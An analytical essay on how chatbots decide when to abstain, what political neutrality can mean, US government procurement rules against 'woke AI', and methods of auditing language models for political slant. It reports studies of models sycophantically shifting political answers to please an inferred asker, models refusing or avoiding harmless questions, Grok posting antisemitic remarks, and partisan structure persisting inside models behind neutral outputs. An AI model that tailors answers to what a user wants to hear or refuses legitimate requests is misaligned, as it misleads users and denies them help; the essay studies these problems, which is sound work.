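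Arithmetic can correct the 2 to a 3, but it can't settle whether 75 per cent is the right threshold. Kalai and colleagues call the true value of a response "context specific and subjective", and note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. They propose stating the scoring in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. When a question stated its scoring, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering. It deliberately doesn't tell them about its penalty of 4, in order to measure how they behave for ordinary customers. Those customers get whatever threshold the builder's training produced, and they rarely know what it is.

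A hidden threshold can slant a chatbot's answers even if everything it says is well supported. Suppose a certain wage rise has an 80 per cent chance of cutting teenagers' working hours and an 80 per cent chance of reducing staff turnover. A builder who especially fears discouraging wage rises might penalise mistakes about harms by 9 points and mistakes about benefits by 1. The chatbot would then tell users about the turnover but say "I don't know" about the hours. Checking each statement would not reveal the slant, because it lies in what the chatbot declines to say.

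### Training models to hold back

Builders can also use these scores as rewards in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The reward for "I don't know", r, varied between runs, and answering had the higher expected reward when the chance of being right was above (1 + r)/2. The last two columns show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know".

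| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When "I don't know" scored −0.5, a blind guess among four options did no worse on average than holding back, and both models always answered. When it scored 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell to 10 per cent, but it also gave fewer right ones, and Granite stopped answering altogether. The ranking of the four versions of Qwen depends on this score. The most cautious version ranks highest at 0.3 and lowest at −0.5, although the test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

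Rewards also can't strengthen a behaviour that a model hardly ever shows. On open-ended maths problems, "I don't know" made up 0.03 per cent of Granite's answers before training and none after training with a reward of −0.25. Showing it examples of "I don't know" first, and then training with a reward of −0.5, raised the share to 39 per cent. Wrong answers fell from 54 to 26 per cent, but right ones also fell from 46 to 35 per cent.

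*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches on a larger Qwen model. Training the model itself with threshold-based rewards brought no consistent gain, at least with a small training budget. Training a separate component to judge whether each answer was right worked better. On one set of trivia questions, the system answered 30.9 per cent of the questions instead of 20.2, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. On a second set, it still scored below a system that never answers.

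Telling a model the threshold may have little effect. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75 per cent, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Moon notes that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 study did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75 and 90 per cent they all still scored below a model that never answers. A line about reply format may therefore change a model's caution far more than the threshold its builder chose.

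### What every proper rule agrees on

Much of this does not depend on anyone's values. All proper rules reward honest probabilities, so switching between them never gives a forecaster a reason to lie. If Ana and Ben had both known that the rate was 1 per cent, both would have reported it under either rule and tied. The choice of rule matters because real forecasts are imperfect, and rules differ in how heavily they penalise particular errors. Karaca adds that once someone has chosen the test data and the measure, comparing a program's predictions with the labels requires no social values.

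A forecast with a lower loss than another at every threshold also scores better under every proper rule, because each rule adds up those losses with weights that are never negative. In the solar flare comparison, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts had a lower loss than the Korean agency's at every threshold, so people with very different stakes would all have preferred them. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the loss at every threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If two lines cross, as Korea's and Dublin's do, readers can compare the forecasts at the thresholds that match their own stakes, which a single score would not let them do.

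Chatbot builders could do something similar by keeping the threshold outside the model. The model, or a separate component like Terven and colleagues', estimates the probability that an answer is right, and a rule shows the answer only if the estimate is high enough. The builder can then publish the threshold, and a café owner or union organiser could adjust it. Moon found that raising the threshold reliably reduces the number of questions answered, but the rule depends on good probability estimates. When Moon adjusted the estimates using one set of questions and applied the same adjustment to another, the rule did worse at a 75 per cent threshold than simply telling the model that it could abstain.

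## What neutrality can mean and which kinds are attainable

A user who dislikes a builder's threshold, raters or labels may ask for a neutral chatbot instead. "Neutral" has at least three meanings in political philosophy, and an answer can be neutral in one sense but not the others.

### Procedure, aim and effect

Philosophers worked out these meanings for governments. For a chatbot, they come to roughly this:

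- Neutrality of procedure: the builder applies the same rules to every side.
- Neutrality of aim: the builder does not intend to help any side.
- Neutrality of effect: the chatbot's answers leave every side as popular as it would otherwise have been.

*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) summarises what John Rawls and Joseph Raz concluded about these three kinds of neutrality. Rawls thought that nobody could achieve all three, and gave up on neutrality of effect because schools, for instance, inevitably influence the social climate. Raz similarly held that any serious political morality affects which ideals people adopt. Rawls did think that a state could be neutral in aim, by doing nothing intended to favour one person's overall view of life over another's.

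Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their town's vote on raising the minimum wage, and 600 support the increase. The best estimates are that the increase would eliminate 200 jobs and raise the pay of 5,000 workers. The builder's rule is to report the best estimate of every effect economists have measured, so the chatbot gives both figures. Sixty supporters who had expected no job losses change sides, as do ten opponents, so support falls to 550. The chatbot's procedure was neutral, but its effect on opinion was not, because it moved more people against the increase than towards it.

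To be neutral in effect, the builder would have to test different answers and keep one that changed equal numbers of minds in each direction. That might mean leaving out the 200 jobs or adding a moving story about a low-paid cleaner. Either change would give one side special help and make voters less well informed. The builder would also need a baseline. If opponents had been advertising a loss of 2,000 jobs, the true figure of 200 might help supporters.

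A builder can also follow a neutral procedure without having a neutral aim. Someone who wants the rise to fail might choose the rule about measured effects because job losses are easier to count than dignity at work. The rule would still apply to both sides. A builder who wanted to help neither side might notice the problem and have the chatbot mention unmeasured effects too. So one question can have three "neutral" answers: the two figures, the figures plus the unmeasured effects, or whatever wording keeps support at 600.

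### Is full neutrality impossible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. It gives several reasons why no AI system can fully achieve this, some more convincing than others.

Fisher and colleagues argue that being neutral itself means endorsing values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. A believer who thinks that false religions deserve no hearing won't regard an even-handed answer about religion as neutral. But when a café owner and a union organiser both accept that the other may argue their case, a chatbot can rely on tolerance without favouring either. Fisher and colleagues concede that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the underlying values.

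They also point out that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. This is a good objection to a chatbot that recommends a 5 per cent rise because one side wants 10 per cent and the other wants no rise, but not to one that explains all three positions and recommends none of them.

They argue that doing nothing isn't neutral either, because it favours whichever side is already stronger. If employers can afford ten times as many advertisements as the union, a silent chatbot leaves their advantage in place. But that silence fails to be neutral in effect, a standard Rawls had already abandoned. A builder who keeps the chatbot silent on every local vote, whichever side is richer, can still be neutral in procedure and aim.

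Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone could confirm neutrality, since consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know another person's intentions. But a builder can have honest intentions without being able to prove them, and experiments can at least estimate how an answer changes opinions. Procedure is usually easier to check than intentions or effects, because a builder can publish the rules.

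Fisher and colleagues argue on technical grounds that training text and raters already lean one way or another. The evidence on both supports this, though it shows that neutrality is hard for today's builders, not that it is impossible. They add that chatbots choose words partly at random, so even a chatbot that is balanced on average can give a slanted answer, which matters to someone who asks only once.

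The argument rules out a chatbot that is neutral towards everyone and in all its effects, but not one that applies the same published rules to particular sides of a particular question. Fisher and colleagues also look for something short of full neutrality, and quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

### Eight approximations

They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. The table applies each to a user who asks whether to vote for the wage rise.

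| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to discuss the vote | The user gets no help |
| Answer | Avoidance | It states the current minimum wage | It may confuse the user or seem to endorse the current wage |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
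| Answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer may still sway the user |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives the owner and the organiser the same answer | It ignores relevant differences between them |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It gives each of them an answer that fits their politics | It reinforces what they already believe |
| System | System transparency | The builder publishes the chatbot's known leanings | The leanings remain |
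| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Different chatbots give different answers | Users may be confused, and some chatbots may spread falsehoods |

Fisher and colleagues judge each approach by whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves the user in control. None meets all five standards. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on control. But a chatbot that gives everyone the same slanted answer would still be uniformly neutral, so uniform neutrality is not enough on its own.

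Uniform and reflective neutrality are opposites, so requiring a system to be "neutral" without specifying which kind gives its builder little guidance. Reflective neutrality may suit someone who wants to know which candidate shares their views, but on factual questions it amounts to sycophancy.

Neutrality through diversity works only if people know how each chatbot leans and compare several. Fisher and colleagues think a balanced range of chatbots does not exist yet, since most current models lean liberal. Having more companies to choose from might not create one if they all train on much the same web pages. To help users compare, the researchers propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a system's leanings and their likely sources, with separate versions for different countries and languages.

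### What chatbots did in practice

Fisher and colleagues wanted to see which of the four answer-level approaches chatbots use, so they wrote mostly American questions about voting, human rights, political opinions and conspiracy theories, along with some harmful requests. They then chose the response they considered best for each type. They chose a direct answer for voting and human rights, and reasonable pluralism or a clearly labelled bias for political opinions.

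GPT-4o came closest to their choices. It set out several views on 99.3 per cent of the political opinion questions and refused all the harmful requests. Llama 3.3 took a side without labelling its bias on 8.1 per cent of the opinion questions, and DeepSeek's R1 did so on 20.8 per cent. Llama failed to refuse 30 per cent of the harmful requests, and R1 failed to refuse 83 per cent.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious of the four models. On questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it presented several views 68.8 per cent of the time and avoided the question 16.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4o directly answered 64.6 per cent of these questions. Newer models have replaced all four. GPT-4o classified the responses, including its own, and when two people checked a small sample of the classifications, agreement was 75 per cent.

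The researchers call their preferred responses subjective, and the questions about rights show why. Saudi Arabia abstained from the 1948 vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, partly because the text included a right to change one's religion. Many Americans will find a chatbot evasive if it presents this right as debatable, while a conservative Saudi will think it has taken a side if it presents the right as settled. Treating the declaration as settled is a value choice, and Claude's caution is a fault only to people who make the same choice.

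The study counted refusals but did not measure what users lost when a chatbot refused. Fisher and colleagues argue that refusals frustrate people, especially when the request was harmless, and could stop members of a minority from learning their rights. Refusals can also introduce a slant. A chatbot that jokes about one party's candidate but refuses to joke about the other's is not neutral, even if each refusal looks prudent on its own.

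### Executive Order 14319

The US government has written a definition of neutrality into its purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which requires agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

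This rule is partly about intent, because it includes the word "intentionally", and its exception for visible judgments resembles output transparency. A developer would not break that part of the rule if its model leaned left by accident or if it disclosed the lean.

The government argues that ideological agendas make models less accurate, and that Americans of all ages will rely on AI to learn and get information. It is hesitant to regulate models sold to private customers, but sees a duty not to buy models that sacrifice truth to ideology. The order gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

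These examples are persuasive, but they involve different problems. The pictures of the Founding Fathers were factual errors. The second model broke neutrality of procedure by treating the same request differently for different races. The answer about misgendering was a moral judgment, though one that few people of any political view would defend.

The order's definition of DEI goes further than the examples. It covers distorting facts about race or sex, but also incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Some claims about these concepts are factual. For example, researchers can test for discrimination by sending employers matching job applications under different names. A model that reports the results is seeking the truth, but an official might decide that it is also promoting a dogma.

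DEI is the only dogma that the order names, although the words "such as" leave room for others. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, described DEI as the order's main target. A defender could reply that several studies have found a left-leaning slant in models, so a fair rule against slant would mostly affect the left. That could justify unequal results, but it doesn't explain why the rule itself should name an outlook from only one side.

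### From the order to contracts

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. The December 2025 memo by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

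The memo relies mainly on disclosure. Every company that offers a language model must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about training, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and tests for bias. It can also ask for the standing instructions (the "system prompt") that tell the model how to respond when information is contradictory or open to interpretation. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's internal numbers where practical. They must make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if the company refuses to correct a violation.

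This is more workable than requiring proof of neutrality, and much of it would help buyers of any political view. But the memo doesn't define "ideological dogma" or set a maximum level of bias, so each agency has to decide what the documents show.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, tried to write a standard contract clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI again and omitted the order's exception for judgments that users ask for or can see. It also let the government keep secret the benchmarks it used to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Secrecy has a legitimate use, since companies can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen, but it also means they may not know what the government counts as ideology. The law firm Baker Botts warned that officials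 might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological content, even though state laws increasingly require such tests.

A second draft in June was stricter in that it dropped a phrase that had required only "commercial efforts" to comply, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. In August the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations urged GSA to remove the principles. They argued that nobody had explained how to implement or measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy", and that an administration could use the vagueness to push companies towards its own politics. A company that lost its contract could also have to pay for removing its model.

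GSA dropped much of the language from its final version, which became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. The ban on partisan or ideological judgments is gone, Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Companies must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government can still test for unsolicited ideological content and suspend a model at any time.

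Critics were relieved but not fully satisfied. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman saw the changes as a sign of how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still pressure companies, though less easily than under the earlier drafts.

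The Pentagon has kept closer to the order. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes an October 20 memo that calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract language for enforcing the principles. Staff can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. Two companies selling the same model to different parts of the government may therefore have to meet different definitions of neutrality.

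### The rules that developers and China have written

OpenAI's published Model Spec sets rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can ask for a one-sided essay against the wage rise, but the model shouldn't drift towards one because the user sounds like an employer. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise concerns only what OpenAI intends, and it doesn't cover a chatbot that another company builds on an OpenAI model.

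OpenAI acknowledges that deciding what is "helpful and safe" inherently involves value judgments, and that a more intelligent model would not remove the need to choose. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* criticised the Model Spec for implying that a model can give "important context" without entering the controversy. The objection is fair, because the two sides often disagree about which facts count as context.

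*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, says Claude should hold back its opinions mainly where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic also wants Claude to give competing views equal depth and engagement. These aims are compatible only if Claude can tell whether the evidence on a question is clear or ambiguous.

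In published instructions from July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims within days, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks. Neither instruction named a political party, but an instruction to distrust the media, like the organiser's distrust of the employers' association, can change a conclusion without adding any evidence about the subject.

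China's rules do not aim at neutrality between political views. The government's interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". They also require companies to take steps to improve accuracy, and the two requirements conflict whenever an accurate answer embarrasses the state. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer. The American order is much narrower than these measures, because it covers only what the government buys.

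### Balance and accuracy

Most of these rules leave the builder to decide which questions are still open. Fisher and colleagues warn of false balance, in which presenting opposing views equally can make a weak view look as credible as a strong one. Squared error gives a rough measure of the harm. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 95 per cent likely. Reporting 95 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.0475. If an answer presents both sides so evenly that the reader settles on 50 per cent, the expected error is 0.25, about five times as large.

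Equal treatment is more suitable for disagreements about values, such as whether higher pay for 5,000 people is worth the loss of 200 jobs. To answer well, an AI system can state the estimated job losses plainly and then present the best case on each side of the moral question. It shouldn't invent a second estimate for balance, or treat the first as proof that the pay rise is wrong.

Someone still has to decide when a factual question is settled. Public agreement is a poor test, because a party could reopen any question by denying the answer. Expert agreement is better, but someone has to choose the experts. Relying directly on the evidence raises Rudner's question of how much evidence is enough.

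Using one threshold for everyone does not make the decision neutral in every sense. Suppose that, on the evidence, a claim that supporters of wage rises cite is 92 per cent likely to be true, and a claim that opponents cite is 88 per cent likely.

| Probability needed to call a claim settled | Supporters' claim | Opponents' claim |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Settled | Settled |
| 90% | Settled | Disputed |
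| 95% | Disputed | Disputed |

All three thresholds are neutral in procedure, since each applies equally to both claims. But with a threshold of 90 per cent, the chatbot can state one side's claim as fact while describing the other's as disputed. If the builder picked 90 after seeing these probabilities, the aim may not have been neutral either. Fixing the threshold in advance would guard against that. Reporting the probabilities themselves, 92 and 88 per cent, as Jeffrey would have preferred, would show the reader how small the difference is.

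Choosing between 85 and 95 per cent is a value choice even for a builder with no interest in wages. The builder can be neutral between the café owner and the organiser, but not between people who disagree about whether it is worse to state a falsehood as fact or to cast doubt on a sound finding.

Some moral questions are closed too. Hardly anyone today wants a balanced answer about whether slavery was wrong, because of a moral judgment that most people now share rather than any probability threshold. In Charleston in 1800, a rule to present every view that respectable people held would have required a defence of slavery. Rawls deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague, so a builder who promises to include all reasonable views still has to decide which views count as reasonable. Under the OMB memo, an agency can ask to see the instructions that set out that decision, but an ordinary user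 has no such right.

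## Testing finished systems for slant

Ordinary users can't see a builder's instructions, but they can question the finished chatbot and study its answers. Researchers do this systematically in an output audit, which tests a finished system only by its answers. They usually measure political slant, a tendency to favour one political side relative to a stated reference point. Two audits of the same chatbot can disagree simply because they use different reference points.

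### Quizzes, votes and surveys

Many audits use a political quiz written for people. The most widely used is the Political Compass Test, which asks how strongly the respondent agrees with 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed." Its neutral point is the middle of a scale, which depends on the choice of statements. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified the statements and counted 36 where agreeing is the right-wing answer and 20 where it is the left-wing one, so someone who agreed with everything would score right of centre.

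Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, object that such quizzes contain only a few dozen statements picked by experts, and that small changes in wording can change a model's answers. They had models vote for or against thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, then compared the models' votes with the parties' votes. This method places the neutral point somewhere among one country's parties, so it shifts when those parties change their positions.

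In the Netherlands, the models were close to the centre-left parties on economics. On social issues, they were closer to two Christian parties than to the progressive parties whose economic views they shared. A single left–right score would hide this difference. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that one-axis tests are insufficient. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested were small or old, so today's chatbots may vote differently.

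Other auditors compare a model's answers with the public's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues asked language models questions from Pew Research Center opinion polls. The leading models resembled educated, liberal Americans more than the public as a whole. The researchers measured resemblance using the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how many answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one set of answers into the other.

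Suppose a poll asks whether the minimum wage is too low, about right or too high. Democrats split 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and Republicans split 30, 40 and 30. A model always answers "about right". 80 per cent of its answers would have to move one step to match the Democrats, and 60 per cent to match the Republicans. Dividing by the longest possible move, two steps, gives distances of 0.4 and 0.3. The model therefore counts as closer to the Republicans, even though it always picks the middle option.

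A model is neutral on this measure if it is equally far from both parties, whether or not its answers are accurate.

### Matched requests and graded answers

People rarely ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires, so companies have developed tests with more natural requests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as arguing for the Democrats' healthcare policy and arguing for the Republicans'. A language model judges whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. The test counts equal treatment as neutral, so it doesn't need to define a political centre. But someone has to decide which requests are counterparts, and two equally misleading essays can get a perfect score.

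Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. OpenAI's GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched Claude's 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. The higher figure suggests the grading was consistent, but two models trained on similar text could share a slant. The models also applied the instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says Claude may have put more weight on whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation.

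Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, ran Anthropic's test on newer models and added a stricter one. They paired 50 left-wing and right-wing topics, such as labour unions and the US Chamber of Commerce, and asked models to explain how good or bad each one is. To measure "sentiment consistency", a grader looks for differences in rhetoric, such as caveats that appear on one side only. "Helpfulness consistency" actually measures average helpfulness, because the grader scores each answer separately. A model that refused every request would therefore score zero on it, despite treating both sides alike.

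| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

These results date from May 2026, and newer versions have since replaced most of the models. The top three score as almost neutral on Anthropic's test but far from neutral on sentiment consistency, because two answers can be equally thorough and still differ in tone. The percentages don't show which side a model favoured.

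Newer models were not reliably better. When Phan and colleagues averaged their two measures, GPT-5 scored 64.7 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 43.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 57.2. Anthropic had scored Grok 4 at 96 per cent in November 2025, so either Grok 4.3 is much less even-handed than Grok 4 or the set-up of the test strongly affects the score.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades answers one at a time. The test has five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI defines neutrality by its own idea of objectivity, set out in its Model Spec. The standard is strict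 enough that even the sample answers OpenAI wrote as a guide did not get perfect scores.

OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models. Charged liberal questions reduced models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1 per cent of responses were political, for example, up to 1 per cent of those could be biased.

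Grading answers separately can miss a slant that appears only when answers are compared. For example, a chatbot might warn about lost jobs in every answer about unions but never mention low pay in answers about employers. Each answer could still pass, because the warning may be reasonable in any single answer about unions.

### Letting users judge

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers for slant, according to Stanford GSB. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as biased towards Democratic views. Google's Gemini models seemed the most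 neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, though the study came out before GPT-5.

On this approach, an answer is neutral if users see no slant in it. The agreement between the parties is good evidence that Republicans weren't just objecting to answers they disliked. But an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who is misinformed, and users won't notice a slant that they all share. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. But an answer could seem less slanted because it sounds less certain, even if it favours the same conclusion.

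### How answers change with the asker

All these audits are meant to measure the model, but a chatbot's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 30,990 responses to the Political Compass Test, a shorter Pew quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew polls.

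When told nothing about the person asking, all six models leaned left on all three tests. Their Political Compass scores ran from −1.23 to −0.42, on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 per cent of the poll questions.

The researchers then took the 500 poll questions that divided the parties most and added a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On a set of 30 questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

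| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) | Models thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker was conservative, the share of answers closer to Democrats' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. Five of the six also moved to the right of centre on the Political Compass. The progressive asker made little difference. Measured by distance from the parties' poll answers, the average rightward shift for the conservative asker was about eight times the leftward shift for the progressive one.

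Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the usual test questions already suggest a particular kind of asker. When they asked the models to describe the asker, 94 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or similar. In their account, models predict that such a person wants left-leaning answers and partly tailor their answers to match, which would explain why saying that the asker is progressive has little further effect. If so, a standard audit measures sycophancy as well as the model's own lean.

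The imbalance could instead come from a ceiling effect, because answers already on the left can't move much further left. Starting from 70 to 77 per cent, the share of answers closer to Democrats' could rise by at most 30 points but fall by as many as 77. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the share rose by about 58 per cent of the possible increase for the progressive asker and fell by about 61 per cent of the possible decrease for the conservative asker. By that rough measure, the models adapted about equally to both.

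The distance measure is also limited because Democrats disagree among themselves, so a model that gives one answer per question can't match them exactly. The eightfold difference therefore can't show whether the models started on the left because of their own lean or because of a guess about the asker.

Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as a sign that models adapt to their audience. But with only six models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. It could also arise because a model that starts further left has to move further to reach the same place.

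Other results suggest that the models have a left lean of their own. The researchers also described the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree with a mailed survey, or a student doing civics homework. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the retiree and ordinary American descriptions moved the answers about 0.03 away from the Democrats' answers, and the student description barely moved them. Describing the asker as a conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. If the lean came mainly from pleasing an imagined liberal academic, the retiree description should have made a bigger difference.

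The models also rated the undescribed asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. The models may have picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted because they treated it as correct. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean is real under the usual test conditions, and don't claim that it would disappear if the question were truly neutral.

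Another difficulty is that a model could read the introduction "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites work that separates statements about the user ("I am") from instructions to play a role ("You are"). Törnberg and Schimmel think some of the shift probably comes from following instructions. But they found a smaller version of the same pattern when the asker was introduced as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which is harder to mistake for an instruction.

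The most likely explanation is that these models lean left by default and also adapt to the user. A single score therefore can't predict what they will say about the minimum wage to a café owner who mentions voting Republican. Auditors can account for this by varying the asker and hiding the asker's identity from the grader. *Poli-Bias* (2026) does both for international conflicts. A law student from one of the two countries in a conflict asks for an analysis, and the grader doesn't know which student received which answer.

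### Partisan structure behind neutral answers

Even with many kinds of askers, an output audit can't show what happens inside a model. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the inner workings of the base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with those of the chat version. Earlier work had trained a classifier to tell Republican from Democratic tweets by using the chat version's internal numbers as it processed 190,491 tweets from members of Congress. The classifier gives any text a partisan score:

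score = h · w

Here h is a list of 4,096 numbers from the model's 18th layer, and w is the list of weights that best separates the parties. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the score, which is higher for text that resembles Republican tweets.

Tam had both the base and chat versions of the model complete 84 sentence openings. The base model's completions called Medicare for All a disaster and abortion access a right, while the chat version's described the policy or listed arguments on both sides. The base model's classifier scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the chat version's from −0.01 to 0.39. Tam interprets the narrower range as post-training compressing the partisan signal, but warns that the base model's scores have no established partisan meaning because the classifier was trained only on the chat version.

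Internal measures also need a reference point. The chat version's average score was 0.17, which is nominally Republican, although its answers didn't lean right. About two thirds of that score was a constant from the tweet collection. Part of the rest reflected a formal style with numbered lists, which was more common in the Republican tweets.

Tam then used another program to break the internal numbers down into 32,768 features, and found five that responded to recognisable party talking points. Some were active in the base model on some of the 84 prompts, but none was active in the chat version on any of them. In a steering test, Tam added to both versions' internal numbers as they wrote, to push them towards particular features. Pushing towards a feature linked to attacks on Joe Biden made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the chat version still described them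 neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the text the model writes.

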